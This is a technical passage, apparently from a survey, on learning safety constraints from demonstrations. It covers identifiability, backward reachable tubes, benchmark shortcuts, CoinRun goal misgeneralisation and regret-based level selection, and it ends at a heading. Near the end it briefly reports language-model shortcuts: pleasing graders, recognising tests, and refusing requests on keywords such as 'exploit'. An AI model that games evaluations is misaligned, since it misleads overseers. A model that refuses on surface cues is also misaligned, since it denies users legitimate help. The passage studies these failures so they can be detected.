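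The procedure needs a stopping rule. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an objective that weighs the probability of the demonstrations against the number of forbidden items, and the researcher sets the weight. Shah and colleagues stop when adding another constraint raises the average log-probability of a demonstration by no more than a threshold, and they give 0.01 to 2 as its effective range.

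That range is wide enough to change which routes the learner forbids. In the earlier example, three routes are worth 2, 1 and −3, and the expert takes the one worth 1. Forbidding the route worth 2 raises the log-probability of the expert's choice by 1.30, and then forbidding the route worth −3 raises it by another 0.018. With a threshold of 0.01, the learner forbids both routes. With 0.05 it forbids only the route worth 2, and with 2 it forbids nothing.

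Liu and colleagues write in their benchmark paper that researchers guarantee identifiability by assuming a known reward and looking for the minimum constraint set. This guarantees identifiability only in the sense that the procedure is meant to return a single answer. The researcher chooses to prefer small constraints, and the answer will be wrong if the true constraint is not the smallest one that fits the training evidence. In Chou and colleagues' grid, if both of the doubtful cells are forbidden, a learner with this preference will leave one of them out.

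The remedy also assumes that the expert is close to optimal for the stated reward. If a driver takes a longer route because she likes the view, and the reward counts only time, the learner will infer that the shorter route is forbidden. Which constraint is "smallest" also depends on how the researcher describes constraints. "Never run backwards" rules out many of the Half-Cheetah's states, but it is one short rule if the learner can use the robot's direction as an input.

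Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, go to the other extreme and treat only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe. If two experts each keep their average cost below a limit, an agent that copies one of them, chosen at random for each run, will also keep its average cost below that limit. They prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the set, some constraint fits the demonstrations and forbids that policy. The method works even when the reward is unknown. Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted to replaying its experts' behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

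Both approaches choose between constraints that fit the evidence equally well. Preferring the smallest constraint may allow behaviour that the intended rule forbids, while permitting only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour may rule out harmless behaviour.

### How many experts exact recovery takes

Kim and colleagues try to reduce ties by collecting demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is serving food or clearing the table. The experts visit different states in each task, so fewer safe states go unvisited. The method trains one policy per task and looks for a single constraint that penalises these policies as much as possible compared with the experts.

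They also work out what it would take to recover the true constraint exactly. Let $\rho_k(s,a)$ be how often expert $k$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the expert's behaviour presses against the constraint, so that the expert would earn more reward without it, then the average cost sits exactly at the limit, which Kim and colleagues set to zero:

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_k(s,a)\,c^*(s,a)=0$$

Each such expert supplies one equation, and the unknowns are the values of $c^*$, one for each state-action pair. Exact recovery therefore requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 400 pairs, so it needs 400 experts. Each expert must be optimal for its own task and reach the constraint's limit, and none can be a mixture of the others, because a mixture adds no new equation. Most benchmark tasks, such as controlling a walking robot, have infinitely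 many states, so this result doesn't give a usable number of experts for them.

Kim and colleagues consider this too much to ask and prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose the training tasks and the future tasks are random draws from the same source. A learner can then estimate how well each candidate constraint would do on average across that source if the number of training tasks $K$ satisfies

$$K \ge \frac{A\,T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

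Here $A$ is a fixed constant, $N$ is the number of candidate constraints, $T$ is the length of a run, $\varepsilon$ is the error the designer will tolerate and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Because $\varepsilon$ is squared, halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of tasks required. The number of candidates matters much less. With $\delta$ at 0.05, going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies the required tasks by about 1.7.

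If there are enough tasks and the true constraint is among the candidates, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average, nearly as safe as the experts' and earn nearly as much reward. This guarantee doesn't cover each task separately, so a robot could satisfy it and still break plates in one rare kind of job. It also doesn't cover tasks from a different source or a robot that moves differently.

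### One task or ten in the ant-maze

Kim and colleagues tested whether extra tasks help, using a maze where a simulated four-legged robot can walk through walls but incurs a penalty for doing so. The robot starts at the top left or bottom left and has to reach one of ten goals on the right. Each goal counts as a separate task.

When Kim and colleagues trained the learner on demonstrations of only one task, it inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate constraint on each task and then combining the ten also failed, whether they averaged the constraints or took the highest value in each cell, probably because each constraint forbids ground that only the other nine experts used. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together roughly recovered the real walls.

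The policies matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks after one round of constraint learning, but the maze took more rounds to appear in the learned constraint. A benchmark that measured only behaviour would have given a perfect score from the first round, so it could not have detected the later improvement in the constraint.

### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

Even with unlimited demonstrations, an agent may not learn the constraint the designer wrote down. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the constraint is already broken, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the agent can no longer avoid breaking the constraint, such as a car one metre from the tree and heading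 for it at full speed. The tube includes the failure set, and its size depends on how well the car can brake and steer.

Their lemma is that an expert who avoids only the failure set has the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so an expert must stay out of the tube to avoid failure. Staying out of the tube is also enough, because the tube includes the failure set. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two sets the expert was trying to avoid.

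A theorem then shows which set the learning loop returns. The loop starts with no constraint, and the entropy bonus spreads the agent's visits over every state. A classifier compares these visits with the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where each $\rho$ is the frequency of visits to that state. Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite, so the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

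The theorem assumes an exact solver and an expert who visits every safe state at least occasionally. The second assumption is very strong, because if the expert never visits a safe state, that state's score is also infinite and the learner forbids it along with the tube. Recovering the tube is therefore the best case, and incomplete demonstrations produce invented walls like those in the ant-maze. Using several tasks helps because each safe state then has to be visited by only one of the experts.

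For vehicles that face wind or other disturbances, Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst disturbance that could occur. An expert who meets only mild gusts could pass safely through part of that tube, and the demonstrations would then suggest a smaller one.

### A braking example

A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 metres, and one that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10. If both cars are heading for a wall, they have the same failure set, touching the wall. But at this speed the tube covers the last 20 metres before the wall for the first car and the last 10 for the second.

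A constraint learned from the first car forbids being 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, although the second car could still stop with 5 metres to spare. The difference grows with speed. At 20 m/s, the first car needs 80 metres to stop and the second needs 40. The learned constraint depends on the first car's brakes as well as the position of the wall, so it may be wrong if a designer reuses it on another car.

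### The car experiment

Qadri and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car that has to drive from various starting points to various goals without hitting a round obstacle. They compared an agile car with one that had less than half its range of control over speed and turning. For each car, they trained experts on about 200 tasks and ran Kim and colleagues' method on the demonstrations. They also calculated the true tube with a standard numerical solver. In plots, the learned constraints looked similar to the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger tube.

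They also scored each learned set as a classifier and averaged the results over three runs. The scores were accuracy, precision (the share of marked states that are truly unsafe), recall (the share of unsafe states that the learner marked) and F1, which combines precision and recall. The scores appear only in a bar chart, and they are hard to interpret because Qadri and colleagues present them as evidence that the learner recovered the tube, but according to the caption the comparison is with the failure set. For the less agile car, a learner that recovered the tube perfectly would have perfect recall against the failure set but poor precision, because it would mark many states in which the car has not hit anything yet. The plots are better evidence for the theorem than the scores. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, since each extra task meant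 training another policy and they stopped at about 200.

For a very agile robot, the tube is hardly larger than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues argue that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which gave the impression that learners recover the failure set itself.

### Comparing the learned constraint with the true one

When the designer knows the true constraint, evaluators can compare the learned constraint with it directly. The results of this comparison often do not match the agent's record of violations.

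Kim and colleagues did this with an Ant that had to stay on one side of a diagonal line. They made the problem much easier by allowing only constraints that were linear in the robot's position. After one round of learning, the learned constraint was off by 0.052, and the agent's total cost was 270 lower than the expert's, although it earned 569 less reward. After ten rounds, the error was zero to three decimal places and the agent earned more reward than the expert, but its cost was only 134 lower. Ranking the two rounds by cost alone would have favored the less accurate constraint. In a second task with a speed limit, the error after ten rounds was only 0.006, but the agent's cost was 22 higher than the expert's.

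In one of the mazes tested by Zhang and colleagues, an agent trained purely by imitation, with no explicit constraint, broke the true limit less often than a planner that had the true map. The imitation agent broke the limit in 0.1% of time steps but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points. The planner reached the goal from 19 but broke the limit in 3.2% of steps, because its steering clipped the corners.

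Directly comparing the learned and true unsafe regions can also mislead. To calculate their overlap, Zhang and colleagues mark the highest-scoring 15% of each maze as unsafe for every method. This puts the methods on the same scale, but it hides whether one of them forbids too much overall. They also calculate the overlap for a robot at rest. A motionless robot next to an obstacle can stay there, so at zero speed the tube and the failure set are practically the same, and the choice between them does not affect the score.

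For a moving vehicle, that choice can change the result. If the wall in the braking example is 5 metres thick, then for the car with weaker brakes at 10 m/s, the failure set covers 5 metres of road and the tube covers 25. A learner that recovered the tube perfectly would have an overlap of only 5/25 = 0.2 with the failure set, so it would score badly on a benchmark that used the failure set as its answer key.

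Giving the learner the form of the constraint removes many rival rules but doesn't guarantee that it will find the right limit. In an Ant task with a limit at x = −3, Zhang and colleagues' method estimated −2.05 and an earlier method estimated −3.99. The first estimate would rule out almost a metre of safe ground, while the second would let the Ant go almost a metre past the limit.

### Does recovery matter?

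Kim and colleagues call exact recovery of the constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems. Exact recovery requires the learner to know the constraint everywhere, whereas a robot needs to know it only where pursuing reward might take it. For a single task, they prove that their method can produce a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe, but they don't guarantee that the learned constraint is the true one. This is a sensible goal if a company will only use its robot on tasks like those in training.

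Chou and colleagues want to know which states are unsafe, so that a robot can plan new tasks with different objectives. Their method can report only the cells that are forbidden under every constraint that fits the evidence. If the grid lines up with the true constraint and the sampling is fine enough, this set never includes a safe cell. However, it tends to be much smaller than the true forbidden region.

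The case for recovering the rule itself is strongest when conditions may change. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the constraint is known and the reward is not. In one of its examples, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions and may take the second at most 75% of the time. The second action is worth 2 more than the first, and the expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time. The expert would do the same for any difference above about 1.1, including 5. These differences in value lead to different behaviour only when someone removes the cap. The expert would then choose the second action 88% of the time if it were worth 2 more, and 99% of the time if it were worth 5 more.

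Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under certain conditions, a learned reward works for all nearby changes in the physics and for any constraint limit if and only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant. They also give a condition under which only one reward in a restricted set of candidates fits. Researchers can check this condition in advance if they know the physics. These results do not automatically apply to learned constraints, but they show that data from one setting can fail to settle a question that determines behaviour in another.

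More data from the same setting may never settle that question. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows that some features of a reward can't be inferred from demonstrations under a single set of physical conditions, no matter how many the expert provides. Their method chooses the conditions under which the next demonstration would be most informative. It learned equally transferable rewards from as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the comparison methods.

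Qadri and colleagues suggest a similar approach for constraints, though they leave it to future work. A researcher would collect demonstrations from vehicles that handle differently, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only what all the constraints forbid. With the two cars in the braking example, this would reduce the forbidden stretch from 20 metres to 10. Adding cars with better brakes would shorten it further, but never below the stopping distance of the car that brakes best.

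The disagreement is largely about which claim a researcher wants to make. Kim and colleagues' guarantee supports a claim of wider compliance, averaged over tasks from one source. Constraint-inference benchmarks are meant to support a claim of agreement with the intended rule, even in states that the agent currently has no reason to visit. A new reward may give the agent a reason to visit those states, so the benchmarks' designers can't dismiss recovery of the rule as a distraction.

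### What to check before training

A benchmark designer can carry out most of the necessary checks with the simulator, the demonstrations and the true constraint:

1. Train an agent on the reward alone and see whether it crosses the limit. If it doesn't, the limit costs the expert nothing and the demonstrations carry almost no information about it.
2. Measure how close the experts come to the limit. If they never go further back than x = −2, their recorded positions fit a limit at −2 as well as one at −3.
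3. Map the safe states that the agent can reach but no expert visits, since a flexible learner will probably forbid them. Adding tasks with other goals can fill these gaps.
4. Decide whether the answer key is the failure set or the tube. If it is the tube, calculate it for the robot that gave the demonstrations.
5. Count the constraints that still fit. On a small grid, a computer can list them all. On a larger one, Chou and colleagues suggest declaring one cell safe at a time and asking a solver whether any constraint still fits. If none does, that cell must be forbidden.

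The designer should also compare the demonstrations with the rival rules one by one. On the Half-Cheetah, a single expert run that goes backwards but stops short of −3 rules out "never run backwards". To tell whether the rule is about the obstacle or the coordinate, the designer needs runs in which the obstacle stands somewhere else and the robot can sense it. But no set of safe demonstrations can rule out "go only where the experts went", because every demonstration follows that rule by definition. To find out whether the agent has learned that rule, the designer has to test it on safe ground that no expert covered.

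## Finding the shortcuts that narrow environments allow

An agent with good training evidence may still not learn the intended rule, because something simpler may work almost as well. A shortcut is a way of earning a good score without relying on the intended rule. On the Half-Cheetah's track, for example, the forbidden ground is always behind the robot, so never running backwards is a shortcut.

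Shortcuts like this depend on regularities in the environment. An environment is narrow to the extent that these regularities hold in every training and test run. More test runs don't help reveal the shortcut, because they all have the same regularities.

### What stays fixed in a benchmark

The layout is the most obvious feature to check. If the start, the goal and the obstacles never move, an agent can memorise one safe route without learning what the route avoids. Many layouts make this harder but not impossible. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes agents that memorised a large number of training mazes, even though a program had generated them.

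A hazard can also stay in the same place while everything around it changes. If the forbidden bay in a warehouse is always at the north end, a robot can comply by staying at the south end, no matter how often someone rearranges the shelves.

A fixed reward favors the same positions in every run, so an agent can learn where to stop instead of learning the limit. In Liu and colleagues' Pendulum task, a cart that always stops at −0.012 earns full reward and stays within the limit without having learned where the limit is. A tester would have to move the reward further left to find out whether the cart would still stay within the limit.

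Fixed dynamics allow a similar substitution. The car that needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s can avoid the wall by braking whenever it is 20 metres away. This works as long as the speed, the brakes and the road surface stay the same, but it fails in the rain because the car needs more distance to stop on a wet road.

The form of a constraint can itself make a shortcut possible. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety Gymnasium. Its robots sense their surroundings with simulated lidar, and each lidar sensor detects only one kind of object. A robot can therefore avoid hazards by keeping the reading on one sensor low. This rule works well in Safety Gym but would not help the robot avoid a danger that the sensor doesn't detect.

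### The CoinRun experiments

The best-known demonstration of a shortcut uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the far left and has to reach a coin on the far right without touching any obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A program can generate as many levels as researchers need, but it always puts the coin at the end.

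Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then put the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. The researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Only the coin ever earned a reward, so the reward was not at fault.

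In a later experiment by the company Aligned AI, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only ever moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be luck, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did better by avoiding monsters and lava, and they found that it did not seek out the coin.

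A small amount of variation in training makes a large difference. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ran past the coin less often as the share rose. They report the rates only in a graph. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), the forum post that presented the work, took the graph to mean that 2% was enough to cut these failures to a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. The total score therefore improved less than the fall in ignored coins would suggest.

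The CoinRun experiment is only indirect evidence about constraint learning, because the coin is a goal rather than a constraint. But CoinRun also contains hazards, and the agents learned to avoid them. The obstacles differ from level to level, so an agent has to look at them to survive, whereas it never has to look for the coin. This suggests that varying the position of a hazard in training matters more than the total number of levels, although the comparison is not controlled, because obstacles and coins differ in other ways too.

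Koch and colleagues found similar failures in other games. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to collect a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star. Colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training, so the choice depended on the learning algorithm's bias toward one feature or the other.

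Another experiment shows the risk of inferring an agent's behaviour from one of its parts. The training algorithm uses an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level and did not change noticeably with whether the coin was visible. When Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates alone would have suggested that it would stop. The critic had learned to assign a high value to being near the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. It is similarly risky to infer a policy's behaviour from the learned cost function it was trained under.

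### Lava in unfamiliar levels

Two years before the CoinRun result, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) showed that agents can fail to avoid even a familiar hazard. The experiments used five-by-five grids, each with one goal cell worth 1 point and one lava cell worth −1. A run ended when the agent reached either cell or after 50 steps. All the grids had the same reward and physics, and only the starting arrangement varied.

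The agents trained until they stopped improving, and some performed perfectly on the training grids. On new grids from the same source, they often walked into the lava. A standard agent still did so after training on 1,000 different grids. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly in similar worlds, but those agents trained on 10,000 environments.

Two remedies significantly reduced the number of disasters. One was to train nine agents separately and average their estimates of how good each action was, so that the others would usually outweigh one agent's mistake. The other was a blocker, a classifier that learned from past runs which actions led straight into lava. It blocked any action it rated too dangerous, and the agent then tried its next choice. If it blocked every action, the run ended.

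With more than 100 training grids, the agent that used the blocker solved fewer new grids than the standard agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms.

Kenton and colleagues then tried a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle, training five agents for each training-set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). Combining the five agents did not significantly change how often they fell into lava, apart from a slight improvement with 10 levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the dangerous action comes earlier in CoinRun. In the grids, the agent touches the lava one step after its mistake. In CoinRun, the mistake is a jump, and no action in mid-air can keep the agent out of the lava, so it enters the backward reachable tube several steps before it reaches the failure set.

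Disagreement among the five agents was still useful as a warning. After training on 10 levels, the spread in their value estimates helped predict whether the character would fall into lava on the next step, so a human could have intervened. The spread was less helpful for predicting further ahead or after training on more levels.

Kenton and colleagues' agents failed differently from the CoinRun agents, which competently followed a wrong rule when the coin was moved. Kenton's agents had learned to avoid lava in the arrangements they knew but did not reliably avoid it in others. A violation rate measured only on the training grids would not have revealed this problem, and any benchmark without separate test scenarios carries the same risk.

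### Four agents to run before trusting a score

A researcher can look for shortcuts by testing agents that cannot have learned the rule. If one of them scores about as well as the trained agent, the benchmark doesn't show that the trained agent has learned the rule.

| Agent | How to build it | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Choose the most passive action at every step | An agent can pass without attempting the task |
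| Replay | Repeat the actions from a demonstration and ignore all observations | The test layouts are the same as the demonstrated ones, or nearly so |
| Familiar ground only | Allow the agent to enter only states close to those in the demonstrations | The test never requires an agent to cross safe ground that no expert covered |
| Uninformed | Train as usual, but without the inputs that reveal the constraint | Other features of the environment are enough to produce compliance |

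The inactive agent's most passive action is not always zero force. A cart balancing a pole will drop it if the motor stops, whereas a simulated drone in GUARD, a benchmark discussed below, hovers when its controls are at zero because the simulator cancels out gravity.

The replay agent can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. A walking robot may fall over if it starts one degree off the recorded position, even if the hazards haven't moved. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that memorisation is impossible. A second version that follows the recorded path while correcting its balance is worth trying.

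Koch and colleagues simulated an agent that had memorised a single route on a 20-by-20 grid and moved randomly until it crossed that route. They used a formula that estimates whether a path comes from an agent pursuing a goal or from one reacting only to the cell in front of it. The memorising agent had a 7% probability of being goal-directed. An agent that went to the true goal and an agent that went to the goal's old location both scored over 99.9%. The formula can therefore detect memorisation, but not whether an agent has learned the right goal.

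No published benchmark result exactly matches the agent that stays on familiar ground. Kenton and colleagues' blocker comes close, since it may have refused safe actions in unfamiliar grids. Seo and colleagues' DexDICE stays near its safe demonstrations by design. That may be sensible for a robot in a familiar building, but a constraint-inference benchmark that gives such an agent a top score is not measuring constraint inference.

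Researchers can take information away from an agent in two ways, which test different things. One is to train a new agent without the information, which shows whether the benchmark requires it. For the Half-Cheetah, this would mean removing the robot's x coordinate and anything else that reveals its position. If the new agent still complies, an agent can get a good score without knowing where the limit is.

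Hiding the information from a trained agent shows whether that agent uses it. The result can be misleading, because a blank sensor is unfamiliar and may confuse the agent. A tester can reduce this problem by substituting readings from another run, which look normal but describe the wrong layout. If the agent's violations don't increase, it probably wasn't relying on those readings.

It also helps to express a score relative to the best of these simple agents. Let $S$ be the trained agent's success rate and $S_0$ the simple agent's. The share of the available improvement that the trained agent achieves is

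$$m=\frac{S-S_0}{1-S_0}$$

In Armstrong and colleagues' test, $m$ is 3.63/44.5, or about 8%, which describes the agent much better than its raw score of 59%. Armstrong and colleagues also tested their company's proprietary method, which examined 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward and proposed two possible goals. A person then picked the right one. After further training, the agent trained with this method got the coin in 71.7% of levels, an $m$ of about 36%. In one level, it turned back for a coin that the standard agent had ignored, which is better evidence that it had learned the right goal than its higher score is.

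### Reporting task success beside violations

Inactivity is the easiest shortcut to expose, because an inactive agent fails at the task. Kenton and colleagues report both the share of grids that the agent solved and the share in which it walked into lava. Most of the remaining runs timed out. An agent that stood still would avoid the lava but solve no grids.

Ray and colleagues also publish both numbers for Safety Gym, but they rank any agent that meets the constraint above any agent that doesn't, whatever their rewards. This makes sense if the limit is a legal requirement. But where the hazards don't move, a robot that never moves could outrank one that completes every task and slightly exceeds the limit.

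Something similar happened with Doggo, Safety Gym's four-legged robot. Ray and colleagues averaged the results of its six constrained tasks and scaled them so that an unconstrained agent scored 1 for both reward and excess cost. One version of the usual penalty method had an excess cost of only 0.021, but its reward was 0.0. Doggo could walk well without constraints, and wheeled robots could comply and still earn some reward, so the difficulty was learning to walk and comply at the same time.

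*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) reports similar results for a benchmark built on a different physics engine. In a task where a car has to reach a series of goals among obstacles, three of the four constrained methods kept their average cost within the limit but earned only 2% to 4% of the unconstrained agent's reward. They used 78% to 88% of the cost they were allowed, so the cars were probably moving around and hitting things without getting anywhere, rather than standing still. The low reward shows that an agent can keep its cost low without skill at the task, but it doesn't show what the agent was doing instead.

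Averages can hide this too, because an agent may do the task in some runs and break the limit in others. A clearer report would divide the runs into four groups:

1. The agent finished the task and complied.
2. It finished the task but broke the limit.
3. It complied but did not finish.
4. It did neither.

A more informative benchmark would also report how often the agent was in a position to break the limit. Suppose two robots each break it in 2 of 100 runs, but one came near a hazard in 80 runs and the other in only 4. The first broke the limit in 2.5% of its runs near a hazard, and the second in 50%. The same calculation would help interpret the result for the Walker agent trained with GACL, which never broke the limit but earned almost no reward.

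A shortcut that also completes the task won't show up in any of these figures. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that only runs to the right gets the coin and avoids the hazards, so it falls in the first group every time.

### Does randomisation solve the problem?

Benchmark designers can respond to this problem by changing the layout in every run. Ray and colleagues made this a central feature of Safety Gym, arguing that it stops agents from memorising particular trajectories. Gronauer did the same. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and hazards, and set up 72 test suites.

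| Benchmark | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Terrain and obstacles | The coin is always at the far right |
| Safety Gym | Positions of goals and hazards in every run; three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards across the suite | Within each environment: the robot, the task, the kinds of hazard and the cost rule |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Positions in every run; four robots and four tasks across the suite | Within each environment: the robot, and the number and type of obstacles |
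| GUARD | Robots, tasks, and the number and type of hazards across suites, including moving and airborne ones | Within each suite: the robot, the task, and the number and type of hazards |

Randomising positions is an improvement over one track with one line on it. An agent should do badly in Safety Gym if it replays a recorded route or has learned only to avoid the north end of the room.

GUARD also includes "ghosts", hazards that move slowly towards the robot, so a robot that stands still will normally get caught. When Zhao and colleagues replaced eight stationary hazards with eight ghosts, the cost of an unconstrained agent rose for every robot, in some cases significantly.

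They also found that most of the constrained methods looked safer with ghosts than with stationary hazards, but they calculated this by dividing each method's cost by the unconstrained agent's cost, which was higher with ghosts. If the unconstrained agent's cost rises from 10 to 40 and a method's cost rises from 5 to 10, the method's relative cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though its own cost has doubled. The result shows that the methods coped better than an agent that ignored safety, but not that they became safer.

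Other features don't vary at all. GUARD calculates cost the same way for ghosts and hazards, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks mainly involve locomotion. Safety Gym doesn't divide its layouts into training and test sets, although Ray and colleagues say that users could easily do so.

The cost rule can also conflict with what its name suggests. In Safety Gym's easier goal task, the room contains one fragile vase that the robot may hit without a penalty. In the harder version, touching a vase incurs a cost. A robot trained on the easier version could reasonably learn that vases don't matter. Rearranging the room would not teach it otherwise, because hitting the vase would still have no cost.

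The main weakness of the reply is that randomisation removes a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut relies on. The agents that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 levels, but looking for the coin and looking for the end of the level had worked equally well in all of them.

### How often the rules have to disagree

Suppose a designer does vary the right feature. The remaining question is how often. Let $\alpha$ be the share of test levels in which the intended rule and a rival rule require different behaviour, and let $q$ be the chance that an agent following the rival rule breaks the limit in such a level. If the agent never breaks it elsewhere, then

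$$\text{violation rate}=\alpha q\le\alpha$$

If the two rules differ on only 2% of levels, an agent that has learned the wrong one can violate the intended rule on at most 2% of levels, so it would pass a test that requires a violation rate below 5%. A test of 50 random levels has a 36% chance of containing no level where the rules differ (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The same problem affects training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that may learn a proxy goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. The agent counts as well trained if its score is within a set tolerance of the best possible score. They prove that if the share of levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than this tolerance, an agent can pursue the proxy on every level and still count as well trained.

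They tested this in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the corner in one and on a dish in another. In the third, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and the proxy was to collect more keys than it needed. With ordinary randomised training, agents learned the proxy in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of training levels separated the two goals. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as sufficient in the CoinRun experiment. The share needed evidently depends on the task, so a designer can't assume that a figure from another benchmark will apply.

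### Searching for levels that expose a shortcut

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is to choose training levels according to the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze and the agent goes to the corner, its regret is high, and the training program selects more levels like that one. An impossible maze has a regret of zero because no agent could do better. Selecting levels for low reward would waste training time on impossible mazes.

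In the corner maze, every version of this method taught agents to find the cheese when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals. The best version worked in all three mazes at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001%. But it relied on a program that solved each maze to find the best possible reward, and such a program is rarely available for realistic tasks. When the same version estimated the best reward from the agent's past attempts instead, it did worse than ordinary randomisation in the key maze. Agents hardly ever scored well by chance in the levels that separated the goals, so the estimated regret was too low and the method failed to pick those levels out.

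The method needs a level that separates the goals. If no original level does, the program must be able to create one by editing others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that this works when the edits can move the cheese away from the corner.

They also assume that the reward is reliable in the levels the program selects. When an agent learns a constraint from penalties, the simulator can provide the cost in any level. In inverse constraint learning, the learner has no cost function, so somebody would have to record an expert in each new level. But a benchmark designer knows the true constraint, so she can use the same search to find test levels in which a trained agent breaks it.

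Recent studies have found similar shortcuts in language models. Some can depend on the evaluation itself, such as pleasing the grader or recognising a test, but others are much like the example of the coin at the end of the level. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that tool-using agents could learn during training to choose a tool because of superficial cues in the prompt instead of working out whether they needed it. The shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a related problem in safety training, where a model can learn to refuse requests that contain words such as "exploit" without learning to recognise harmful intent.

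In the tool experiments, an extra reward for using a tool only when it was necessary removed the shortcut without harming performance. Another language model had to judge whether the tool was necessary, so the remedy depends on how accurate those judgments are. The study also found that agents may become more susceptible to these cues as they get better at using a tool. A benchmark designer should therefore repeat the checks on each new agent, even if an earlier, weaker one showed no sign of a shortcut.

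## Testing the constraint under changed conditions

Testing an inactive or uninformed agent can show that a benchmark has a shortcut, but not which rule a particular trained agent has learned. To find that out, the tester has to put the trained agent in conditions where the intended rule and the other rules it might have learned require different behaviour. A distribution shift is any difference between the training conditions and the conditions of testing or use.

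### What each kind of shift can separate

An agent that completes the Half-Cheetah test without a violation may have learned the limit at x = −3, but three other rules would explain the result equally well: never run backwards, go only where the experts went, and keep away from an obstacle at x = −3. Whether a test under changed conditions can distinguish these rules depends on what the tester changes.

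| What changes | Example | What it can separate from the limit at −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Start at x = 8 instead of 0 | A memorised sequence of movements |
| Layout | Extend the track past the furthest point any expert reached | "Go only where the experts went" |
| Task reward | Pay the robot for reaching a point behind it | "Never run backwards", and also "go only where the experts went" if the point is on new ground |
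| Dynamics | Make the floor slippery or the motors weaker | A fixed braking distance |
| Hazard | Move the obstacle or repaint it | "Keep away from the obstacle", or from anything of that colour |

A new starting position is the easiest change to make and usually the least informative, because all four rules let a robot run forwards from familiar ground.

Changing the dynamics doesn't distinguish between the four rules either, because they all concern places or directions. A robot may have learned exactly where the line is and still slide over it on a wet floor. Such a test mainly measures skill, although it can also reveal that a learned constraint has the old robot's stopping distance built into it.

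Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to explain. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, they kept the rest of the game the same, so the agents' failure was hard to attribute to anything else.

### Four tests for the Half-Cheetah

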